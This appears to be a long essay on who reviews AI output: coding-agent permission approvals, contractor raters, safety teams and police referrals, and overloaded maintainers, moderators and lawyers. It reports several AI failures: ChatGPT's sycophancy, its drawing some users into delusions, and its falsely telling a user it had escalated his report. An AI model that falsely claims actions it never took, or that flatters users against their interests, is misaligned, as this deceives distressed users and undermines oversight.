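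Users approve nearly all of the agent's requests. The approval rate, which Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses, was 97% in August, up from 93% earlier in 2026. The increase could mean that users were paying less attention, that the agent was making fewer bad requests, or that a different group of people was using it.

Many users had also reduced the number of permission requests they received. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Some rules allowed any command. Far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell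 commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Users also rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users run about 20% of sessions without it, and experienced users run over 40%, according to CFA UK's summary of the Anthropic study from February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the higher figure applies at roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text. Experienced users therefore still supervise the agent, though they let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption. Anthropic adds that part of the shift away from step-by-step approval may come from people who wanted more independence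 from the start and were only adjusting a cautious default.

### Why frequent requests become routine

The basic problem is that careful checking takes time on every request, but very few requests are dangerous. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous, a proper check takes 20 seconds, and clicking "approve" takes one second. A user who checks everything will spend an average of nearly three hours for each dangerous request they find. After 200 requests, about two thirds of users will not have seen one.

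From their experience up to that point, they learn that approval is safe. They would learn much the same even if they had approved something harmful, because a leaked password or a deleted backup may go unnoticed for weeks. Approving quickly always saves them time right away, while careful checking almost never brings a reward. The agent stops and waits at each request, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this keeps users from starting a large task and walking away.

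Users are also poorly placed to judge many of the requests. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Someone who asked for a faster checkout page has a view on whether to redesign the database, but may have no idea why the agent is asking to run a particular command on a particular folder, and would have to reconstruct its reasoning to find out. This may be another reason users reject plans much more often than individual actions.

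Most requests are probably harmless, so researchers cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit. To find out, they have to plant requests that users should refuse. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment, and testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, which Anthropic did by giving most of these decisions to a classifier. Gusto adopted the new setting because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely. Since mid-May, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of the company's sessions.

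Among business customers that have adopted the automatic setting, developers who use it are interrupted less and ship about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. Some of the difference may arise because those who choose the setting were already the most productive developers, as the early adopters were at the company He and colleagues studied. Any increase the setting does cause gives reviewers more pull requests to check, and they will increasingly be the first people to check any of the agent's work.

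## Who reads chatbot conversations for the AI companies?

Someone chatting with an AI system rarely knows whether another person will read the conversation. AI companies have people read some conversations for two reasons. Raters, many of them contractors, judge the quality of answers so that the company can improve its models, and a rater's mistake slightly worsens a set of training data. Safety staff read conversations that a classifier has flagged. They can ban the user or alert the police, so their mistakes can send armed officers to the wrong person's home.

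### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for its use of raters on real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, drew on leaked documents and prompts to report that hundreds of contractors read a large stream of ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors score the chatbot's replies and write critiques of them. Some of this work trains ChatGPT not to present itself as if it were human, and to flatter users less. Excessive flattery and agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is a serious matter for OpenAI because several lawsuits claim that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides.

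Raters can hardly judge sycophancy from a single reply. A warm answer looks harmless on its own, and a rater has to read the earlier conversation to notice that ChatGPT has agreed with everything the user said for an hour. Correcting sycophancy therefore requires raters to read more of what users confide to ChatGPT, which many use as a therapist or a friend.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they see a conversation, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators that, for the earlier models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it separated conversations from user accounts and ran them through another company's filter, which removed certain categories of identifying information, according to the regulators' 2026 report, published by British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC). Such a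 filter can delete a phone number fairly reliably, but it will have more trouble with details that identify someone only in context, such as being the only midwife on a small island.

If 500 raters each read 100 randomly chosen exchanges a day, they would cover 50,000 of the 2.5 billion daily messages assumed earlier, or one in 50,000. Someone who sends 26 messages a week would then have a chance of up to 3% that a rater reads at least one of them within a year. Across ChatGPT's user base, that would affect millions of people. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

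### Choosing between two edited photographs

Later that month 404 Media reported on similar work for Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can edit photographs on request. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) summarises documents indicating that at least hundreds of reviewers sometimes see users' submissions. In a typical task, the contractor sees the user's request, the original photograph and two edited versions, and chooses the better edit. The contractor considers whether Copilot made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and produced a good image overall.

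The instructions tell contractors to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, go with their first impression. That is reasonable advice for judging image quality, since people often notice that a hand looks wrong before they can explain why. It works less well when the problem is with the request rather than the image.

Contractors described requests to enlarge women's breasts, shorten their skirts or place people in sexual positions. Other tasks contained pro-anorexia material, fetish images of children's cartoon characters and, in one case, eight photographs taken up women's skirts. Some contractors opened these tasks without warning. Microsoft was paying them to judge which edit carried out the request better, not whether Copilot should have accepted it. One complained on an internal message board about having to pick the model that had "generated the appropriate bust size".

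A person has looked at each of these images, so a company could truthfully count them as human-reviewed. But the reviewer only compared two outputs and did not judge whether either was acceptable. If the company also trains on these comparisons, it rewards the model for carrying out the request well, whatever the request was.

The photographs raise a harder privacy problem than text does. One contractor said that faces were always visible. A woman whose acquaintance uploads her picture may never have used Copilot or agreed to its terms, and she has no way to find out that a stranger compared two sexualised versions of it. Microsoft responded that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, which addresses only the user who uploaded the picture.

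At least one company, Prolific, recruits for this work, supplying people to rate AI models and take part in safety evaluations. Prolific acknowledges in its guidelines that generative AI can expose workers to material the researchers did not expect.

### How much time raters get

Raters often have much less time than careful checking requires. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that people who rate Google's AI answers for GlobalLogic, an outside contractor, had 15 minutes for each task, down from 30. This mostly reduces the time for checking, because raters still have to read the whole answer first.

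For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. Many data workers receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the respondents who did said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they lacked adequate training for.

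The sample is small, and a union campaigning on these workers' behalf may well have reached the more dissatisfied among them. The complaint still matters to anyone who relies on the ratings, because a rater who doesn't have time to look up a medical claim, or doesn't know where to look, can still judge whether the answer is clear and sounds confident. A model trained on many such ratings could get better at sounding right without becoming more accurate.

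### Pay and contracts

The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour, the wage used earlier to estimate the cost of reading everything. At the median of 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year if the worker has work all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

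The hourly figure also leaves out time spent waiting. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns less than $12 an hour.

Many contracts guarantee no work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay about training AI between jobs, a television worker recalls a team leader's warning not to rely on the work or expect anything from it. When one project ended, the managers closed its chat channels and shared documents within a couple of hours. The person who told the workers apologised and said they hadn't known it was coming.

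AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers valued choosing their hours and working from home. The arrangement also lets the AI company easily expand or cut its review capacity. But raters can be let go just as they have learned to apply complicated instructions, and those who notice a fault in the process have little protection if they complain. Workers also fear that speaking publicly would break their non-disclosure agreements, and the Copilot contractor who described the uncensored faces spoke anonymously for a similar reason.

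Pay can also fall without warning. In November 2025 Business Insider reported on a $16-an-hour project at Mercor, a start-up that recruits contractors to train AI models. Some of its contractors had earned as much as $60 an hour on earlier projects. One said Mercor had closed a project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. Another said workers had wanted to boycott the new rate but could not afford to. Two months earlier, Mercor's chief executive had said the company paid $95 an hour on average. The $16 rate and the $95 average can both be accurate, because a few thousand well-paid specialists can raise the average far above what many generalists earn.

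### The move towards experts

As models improve, general raters find it harder to tell a good answer from a better one. It takes a geneticist, for example, to notice that a proposed genetics experiment won't work. AI companies have therefore begun to recruit raters by profession.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes doctoral-level questions whose answers OpenAI used to improve its models. One required comparing methods for testing thousands of genetic variants and making a recommendation for a laboratory with less than $50,000 to spend. At least 300 people worked on such questions, spending an average of about two hours on each. At $100 an hour, one answer cost about $200, over a thousand times the 17 cents estimated earlier for a glance.

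OpenAI has recruited other specialists for work that looks even less like rating. Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI*, reported that more than 100 former bankers were building financial models for Mercury, a project to automate tasks that banks usually give their most junior staff. In another project, Stagecraft, freelancers from many occupations invent a character and write tasks the character might do at work. Handshake AI, which began as a job platform for young professionals, has employed about 3,000 to 4,000 people on Stagecraft, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, an excerpt from a Business Insider story.

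Most of these experts produce examples and tests instead of reading what a chatbot told its users. An automated judge can compare thousands of new answers with a single expert's work, so the cost of that work is spread across all of them. At $200, a reference answer that helps to score 10,000 outputs costs two cents per output. The judge still has to apply the expert's standard correctly, and the expert will not see the cases where it fails.

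| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Removing toxic material from ChatGPT, Kenya | Under $2 | Perrigo |
| US data workers (survey median) | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| One general project at Mercor | $16 | Business Insider |
| Simulated workplace tasks, Project Stagecraft | At least $50 | beSpacific |
| Doctoral-level questions | $100 | The Information |
| Financial models, Project Mercury | $150 | Shibu |

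The lowest figure comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which describes work for the outsourcing firm Sama. The highest is at least 75 times as much. Living costs and dates differ, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in purchasing power. Skill and location each explain part of the difference, but their effects can't be separated using these figures. The newer expert jobs have not replaced the general ones. OpenAI was hiring for Project Lily nearly a year after it recruited the bankers.

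### Raters who use AI to rate AI

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

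OpenAI objects to contractors secretly using chatbots, even though developers openly use AI feedback in training. When a developer chooses to use an AI judge, it knows which ratings came from the judge and can compare them with human ones. It can't do this when a contractor secretly asks a chatbot for its opinion, because the chatbot's judgement is labelled as human. The company pays for a human judgement because it might differ from a model's. If the contractor pastes in a real user's conversation, the user's private details may also end up with a second AI company.

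The dismissals don't show how common the practice is. Agencies catch only the contractors whose work looks suspicious, and a rater who lets a chatbot choose between two answers leaves much less evidence than one who copies a chatbot's written critique. Low pay and tight time limits give raters a reason to try it.

### What happens to a flagged conversation

Safety staff see a different selection of conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can take action, including banning the account.

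When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT itself directs them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. If the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe and doesn't hand over the conversation.

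OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, which reviews the reports before sending them to the police. The company can report threats of violence directly to law enforcement. Several reports of abuse material may concern the same user or even the same image, so there may be fewer offenders than reports.

Which conversations get reviewed depends on what the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a period when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions and offering to help others plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread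 the disturbing conversations were. More reviewers would not have helped much, because nothing was sending those conversations to them.

Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded one of those users, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him, so suitable detection was technically possible. But a human reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about 70 hours to read a million words, or nearly twelve working days at six productive hours a day. Reviewers therefore have to decide how far back to read, and they may miss the earlier messages that explain the later ones.

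When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical internal flag. According to Adler, neither claim was true. Users can send real reports to OpenAI, which says that automated systems and trained experts review them. But CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that the campaign group's reports of harmful content got almost no response. Twenty reports is a small sample, and someone may have read them without replying, but a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone read the report.

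Flagged conversations can also overwhelm the people meant to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One member, Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. The work can harm reviewers, and it can come too late to help users. Reviewers start on a flagged chat after the chatbot has already answered, and any backlog adds to that delay. A three-day wait matters little in a fraud investigation that will last for months, but it can make review useless when someone is planning to act that night.

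### From a flag to the police

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on news reports and police documents to describe two cases that show the steps in more detail. At 5:10 on a Saturday morning, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Just after one o'clock the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, which went to human reviewers because of their severity. The company then alerted the authorities, and deputies arrested her at her home. She now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

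About six weeks earlier, on a Friday afternoon, a user in San Francisco had told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him.

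Nearly four days passed between the threat and the call to police. Anthropic has not explained how much of that time was spent flagging the message, waiting for a person to read it, or deciding to call. Each delay would need a different remedy: a better classifier, more weekend staff or a quicker decision by managers.

Anthropic's privacy policy mentions systems that flag conversations for safety review but not the people who then read them. As Brinsa points out, the policy lets the company pass information to the police if it honestly judges that this is needed to protect someone from serious harm. Anthropic's published policies don't specify a threshold for calling the police or who makes the decision.

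Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either. Brinsa also describes research by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who put the same five questions to chatbots from Anthropic, Baidu and Meta. Two versions of Claude correctly said that they could not report a conversation themselves. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that threats of violence automatically went to human moderators for review in real time. The English-language terms for a preview of ERNIE Bot give the operator the right, but not the duty, to review users' content. Other companies can build Meta's Llama models into their own products, and responsibility then falls largely on whoever runs the product. For example, a shop that builds a customer service chatbot on Llama has to decide for itself whether anyone will review threats, including at weekends.

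OpenAI makes far more referrals. It made over 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is just over two a day, few enough that officers and OpenAI's senior staff could examine each in great depth. The heavy workload falls on the reviewers who first have to find those cases among everything the classifiers have flagged.

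Readers can tell very little from the total about whether OpenAI chose well. The company did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest, how many concerned a specific person, which countries they went to or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. A rise could result from a larger number of violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

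### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling police

OpenAI came under the strongest pressure to call the police sooner after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI flagged an account but failed to alert the authorities. Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts* reports that the company has since strengthened its referral rules and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly. It also cites accounts that staff urged the company to notify police about violent conversations and that leaders did not always do so.

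If those accounts are right, more reading alone would not have solved the problem. Even when the system finds a dangerous conversation and a reviewer recognises it, the company will not act if its threshold for action is too high or a manager disagrees. A company that wants to intervene earlier must decide who may overrule a reviewer, and on what grounds.

OpenAI's current criteria are deliberately flexible, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The company says a user may pose a credible and imminent risk without discussing all three of the target, means and timing of an attack. A rule that required all three would be easy to apply, but it would miss anyone who kept one of them private and would not reliably screen out jokes and diary entries. Both of Anthropic's known cases involved a named target and a gun, which is more detail than some serious plotters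 would give.

Wrongful referrals can do great damage. OpenAI linked to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, police accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

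The lawyer's objection deserves an answer whether the case turns out to be a murder prevented or a serious injustice. A violent message reads differently if the chatbot had proposed a piece of fiction or had spent weeks encouraging the user's fears. Investigators who receive only the user's messages can't tell whether either happened. A company that refers someone to the police should also send the chatbot's relevant replies, even when they embarrass the company.

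Reviewers also cannot find out most of what they need to know. They can read that a man says he has bought a rifle, but they can't visit his home or ask his family. Police can, which is an argument for referring uncertain cases. But a visit from police who expect an armed man is itself dangerous, and officers will reasonably assume that the company had good grounds to call. The greater harm of missing a real attack still favours a referral when a threat is specific and the user appears able to carry it out. For vaguer cases, the company could lower its threshold for human review without lowering its threshold for calling the police. It can also end the chat, ban the account or direct the user to help, though a banned user can move to another chatbot, where the company can no longer see what they write.

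### What human reading costs in privacy

When people review more conversations, they invade the privacy of more users, but they can also protect some of them. A classifier may flag a detective novel as a murder plot, and a person who reads the previous ten pages will see the mistake. Without that reviewer, the company would have to ignore the flag or act on it without checking. Reviewers protect users best when they can read the surrounding conversation, but that is also when they learn the most about people who have done nothing wrong.

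Raters have a weaker justification than safety staff for reading private conversations, because nobody's life depends on whether a contractor scores a particular chat. A company could instead ask volunteers to contribute their chats or pay people to write realistic ones. Volunteers would behave differently from ordinary users, so the company would lose some accuracy, particularly on intimate subjects, but that loss may be acceptable for conversations about illness or abuse. At the least, the company should tell users plainly, before they start typing, that a contractor may read what they write.

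OpenAI has proposed a plan that would let far fewer people read users' private conversations. It intends to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company can't read them, and to build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, could then reach a small, vetted team. A leak of OpenAI's stored data would also reveal much less.

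The plan would also make the classifier's misses harder to find, because encryption could prevent auditors from reading unflagged conversations. OpenAI could test the system on invented conversations or on ones that users choose to share, but these might not have included anything like the month-long exchange with Allan Brooks.

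## Who reviews AI output outside the AI companies?

The raters and safety staff described so far work for the AI companies, directly or through a contractor. But much AI output ends up with people with no connection to those companies, such as a volunteer who opens a stranger's AI-written code or a lawyer who signs a brief that a colleague drafted with ChatGPT. The person who used the AI saved time, but someone else has to check whether the result is good.

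### Open-source maintainers

Anyone may use and change open-source software, and on most projects anyone may propose an improvement. The maintainers who decide what to accept are often volunteers. Writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to limit the number of proposals. AI has removed most of that effort, but a maintainer still has to work out whether the change is correct and fits the rest of the program.

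In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 widely used projects, fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, and projected it into 2025. Actual pull requests ran 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 more a week. Projects also merged a smaller share of them. The drop was steepest for people who contributed to a project only once, whose merge rate was 18% below the projection, or roughly two in five instead of one in two.

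On average, the increase was milder than an attack, since 520 extra pull requests a week across 294 projects comes to fewer than two per project. About 497 of the 520 came from people who contributed more than once, so one-time contributors account for very little of the growth. Some of the repeat contributors are probably paid. Kibana, a data-display tool developed by the company Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week to 545 in one year. The estimate of AI's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, because Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without AI.

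An average can hide individual projects that are overwhelmed, though. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into a wide range of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. About one report in six was valid. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports cut that share to one in twenty or thirty, and curl ended the scheme in January 2026 after six years.

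### What makes a change expensive to review

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with experience reviewing code. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the hidden work a reviewer takes on when a change looks finished but leaves its purpose, testing or future ownership unclear. Suppose a stranger submits 400 lines meant to speed up a search page. If the description doesn't explain why the old code was slow, the reviewer has to work it out. If nobody has tried the new code on a large database, the reviewer has to do that too. If the stranger disappears after the merge, the reviewer has to maintain the code.

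Respondents said how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the project's automated tests. For small clean-ups, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), where 52% were likely to accept a person's change and 20% an AI's. Automated tests are a weak check on refactoring because they only cover the behaviour somebody thought to test. The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these gaps, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently.

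Reviewers wanted evidence that a person understood the change. About 65% said they would postpone or skip an AI-written pull request with a vague, generic description, and about half said the same of one that was very large or changed the program's behaviour without adding tests. A newcomer who responded well to initial feedback impressed 82% of them, while an active GitHub profile impressed only 23%.

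Some reviewers had also stopped writing long comments to help beginners do better next time, because they saw little point in explaining things to someone who would paste the comment into a chatbot. One reviewer objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

The survey may overrepresent people with a grievance. The researchers had nearly 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. This makes the percentages less reliable than the explanation of where the time goes.

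### Security flaws found faster than volunteers can fix them

Even good AI output can overwhelm the people who receive it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to search for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of the results. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, and maintainers had received 5,087 reports, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

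VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, based on ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. By these counts, maintainers had fixed either 4% or 12% of what they were sent. The higher figure seems fairer, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had a commercial reason to prefer the lower one.

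In late May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a post on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). The share of reported flaws that have been patched has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

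Anthropic has its own review backlog. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had checked only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities found by October. The new service lets maintainers request free scans and sort through the results themselves. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. A month later, the dashboard showed only 3,225 reports sent directly by the company. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes the lower total mainly to no longer counting duplicate reports of the same flaw, which volunteers had already received.

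Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, curl has rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and has yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic advertises a true-positive rate of 94%, but that covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed. The rate also counts duplicates, and flaws that a maintainer decides not to fix, as correct, so a report can be accurate by Anthropic's definition and still waste a maintainer's time. Severity ratings add to the work. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

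The maintainers who receive unchecked reports asked for them, and a real flaw that nobody reports remains open to attackers. Anthropic says the quality of AI-written reports has improved greatly, and the 629 patches partly support this. But volunteers who agree to receive reports have no more time to handle them than before. Anthropic pays outside firms to check some findings before a maintainer sees them, and it could reasonably pay for more of the checking and patching.

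### Wikipedia, Reddit and peer review

Volunteers also review much of the ordinary writing on the internet. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) cites estimates that AI generates about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40% on LinkedIn. She partly credits volunteers for the difference. Such estimates rely on detection software, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

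Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. A good answer can take hours to write, but a chatbot can answer in seconds, and Reddit's ranking favours whatever appears first. The moderators therefore remove weak answers quickly to leave room for better ones. They used to judge only whether a writer knew the subject, but now they must also judge whether the writer is a person.

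Gilbert admits that her team has banned real people it mistook for bots, and says that users often accuse genuine experts, in one case a famous historian. People still learning English and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. The forum has an appeals process, which gives the moderators more to review. Reddit sells its data to OpenAI, so the moderators' unpaid work helps maintain the quality of the text OpenAI buys.

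Wikipedia's editors have tried to make some of these decisions faster. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that a chatbot wrote the text and nobody checked it. One such sign is a reference to a book that doesn't exist, which an editor can confirm in a couple of minutes, much less time than it takes to judge the whole article. The rule does little about articles that cite real sources but misdescribe what they contain.

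Some academic peer reviewers, who usually judge colleagues' papers for free, have begun using AI to write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. This saves the reviewer several hours, but the paper's author then has to work out which of the chatbot's criticisms are valid.

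### Professionals who sign AI drafts

Lawyers, accountants and consultants get paid to check AI drafts, but they are responsible for the errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in a federal court in New York. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca didn't look up the cases, and Avianca's lawyers told the judge they couldn't find them.

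In June 2023 the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Avianca's lawyers had exposed the fake cases, which LoDuca had not checked, and the judge pointed out that this wasted their time and their client's money.

This mistake was easy to catch. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in a minute or two, and LoDuca had the training and access to do so, as well as the authority to refuse to sign. A draft that cites a real case for something it never decided is more dangerous, because the checker has to read the decision to find the error. A junior lawyer who has to approve forty AI-drafted letters in a morning would have similar responsibility but be far less able to meet it.

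### Freelancers hired to repair AI work

Some clients discover problems in AI work only after they have it, and then hire someone to fix it. According to Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, the Guardian reported that listings for AI clean-up jobs had risen by 87%. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for the work. The percentage doesn't show how many such jobs exist, and the market may still be small.

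The dispute over pay arises because a client with a complete, fluent article thinks it is nearly finished and offers an editing rate. The freelancer may then find that three of its facts are invented, have to check all the others, and end up rewriting the piece for less than they would have been paid to write it from scratch.

### An hour saved and forty minutes spent

Suppose an analyst takes two hours to write a report and a manager takes 20 minutes to check it. With AI, the analyst finishes an hour sooner. But the manager no longer knows which figures the analyst looked up personally, so checking takes 40 minutes longer.

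| | Analyst's time | Manager's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report without AI | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 140 minutes |
| One report with AI | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Two reports with AI | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |

The company saves 20 minutes on each report by using the AI, but it can still lose money if the manager's time costs more than the analyst's. At $30 an hour for the analyst and $60 for the manager, it saves $30 on the analyst and spends $40 on the manager. If two managers have to check every report, the company no longer saves time either.

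The last row matters most to the manager. The analyst will probably use the free hour to write a second report, which increases the manager's checking from 20 minutes to two hours. The company still saves time, since two reports would have taken 280 minutes without AI. But unless the company takes other work off the manager, some of the checking won't happen. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its pull requests had the same problem, and more code went through without human review.

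An employer can move staff from writing to checking, but no one can do this for a volunteer maintainer. When a contributor saves an hour by using AI, the maintainer gets none of that time. Rejected submissions also take time to review. If a maintainer accepts one submission in five and each submission takes an extra forty minutes to review, the maintainer spends more than three additional hours for every accepted change.

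### Reverse centaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow calls people in the manager's position "reverse centaurs", because they assist a machine. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. Doctorow imagines a hospital that buys AI to read X-rays. It could keep all its radiologists and have them look again whenever the AI disagreed with them, which would cost more but catch more tumours. He expects it instead to dismiss most of them and have the rest sign off on the AI's readings too quickly to check them carefully. In his view, the hospital would be paying the remaining radiologists mainly to take the blame when a tumour goes unnoticed.

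The argument is strong where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work and someone else sets the reviewer's pace. A radiologist, for example, can't confirm that a scan is clear without examining all of it. The overworked Polish employment advisers who couldn't properly supervise an algorithm also fit this description well.

It is much weaker where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Finding the cause of a software crash can take days, while confirming a fix may only require running the program before and after the change. An accountant can test an AI-written spreadsheet formula against last year's totals. In such cases the checker understands the result, still saves most of the time and has good reason to accept responsibility. Most of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed were willing to accept an AI's small clean-ups without further explanation, and some said well-prepared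 AI-assisted changes from experienced developers were efficient to review.

*Mata v. Avianca* doesn't fit Doctorow's pattern either, because the lawyers could have checked but didn't. Professional liability works reasonably well here, since the threat of a fine gives lawyers a reason to spend two minutes searching a database, but it can't do much for someone whose employer allows only ten seconds to check. To tell the two situations apart, a court or regulator would need to know how much time the checker had and whether anyone had ever rejected an output without getting into trouble.

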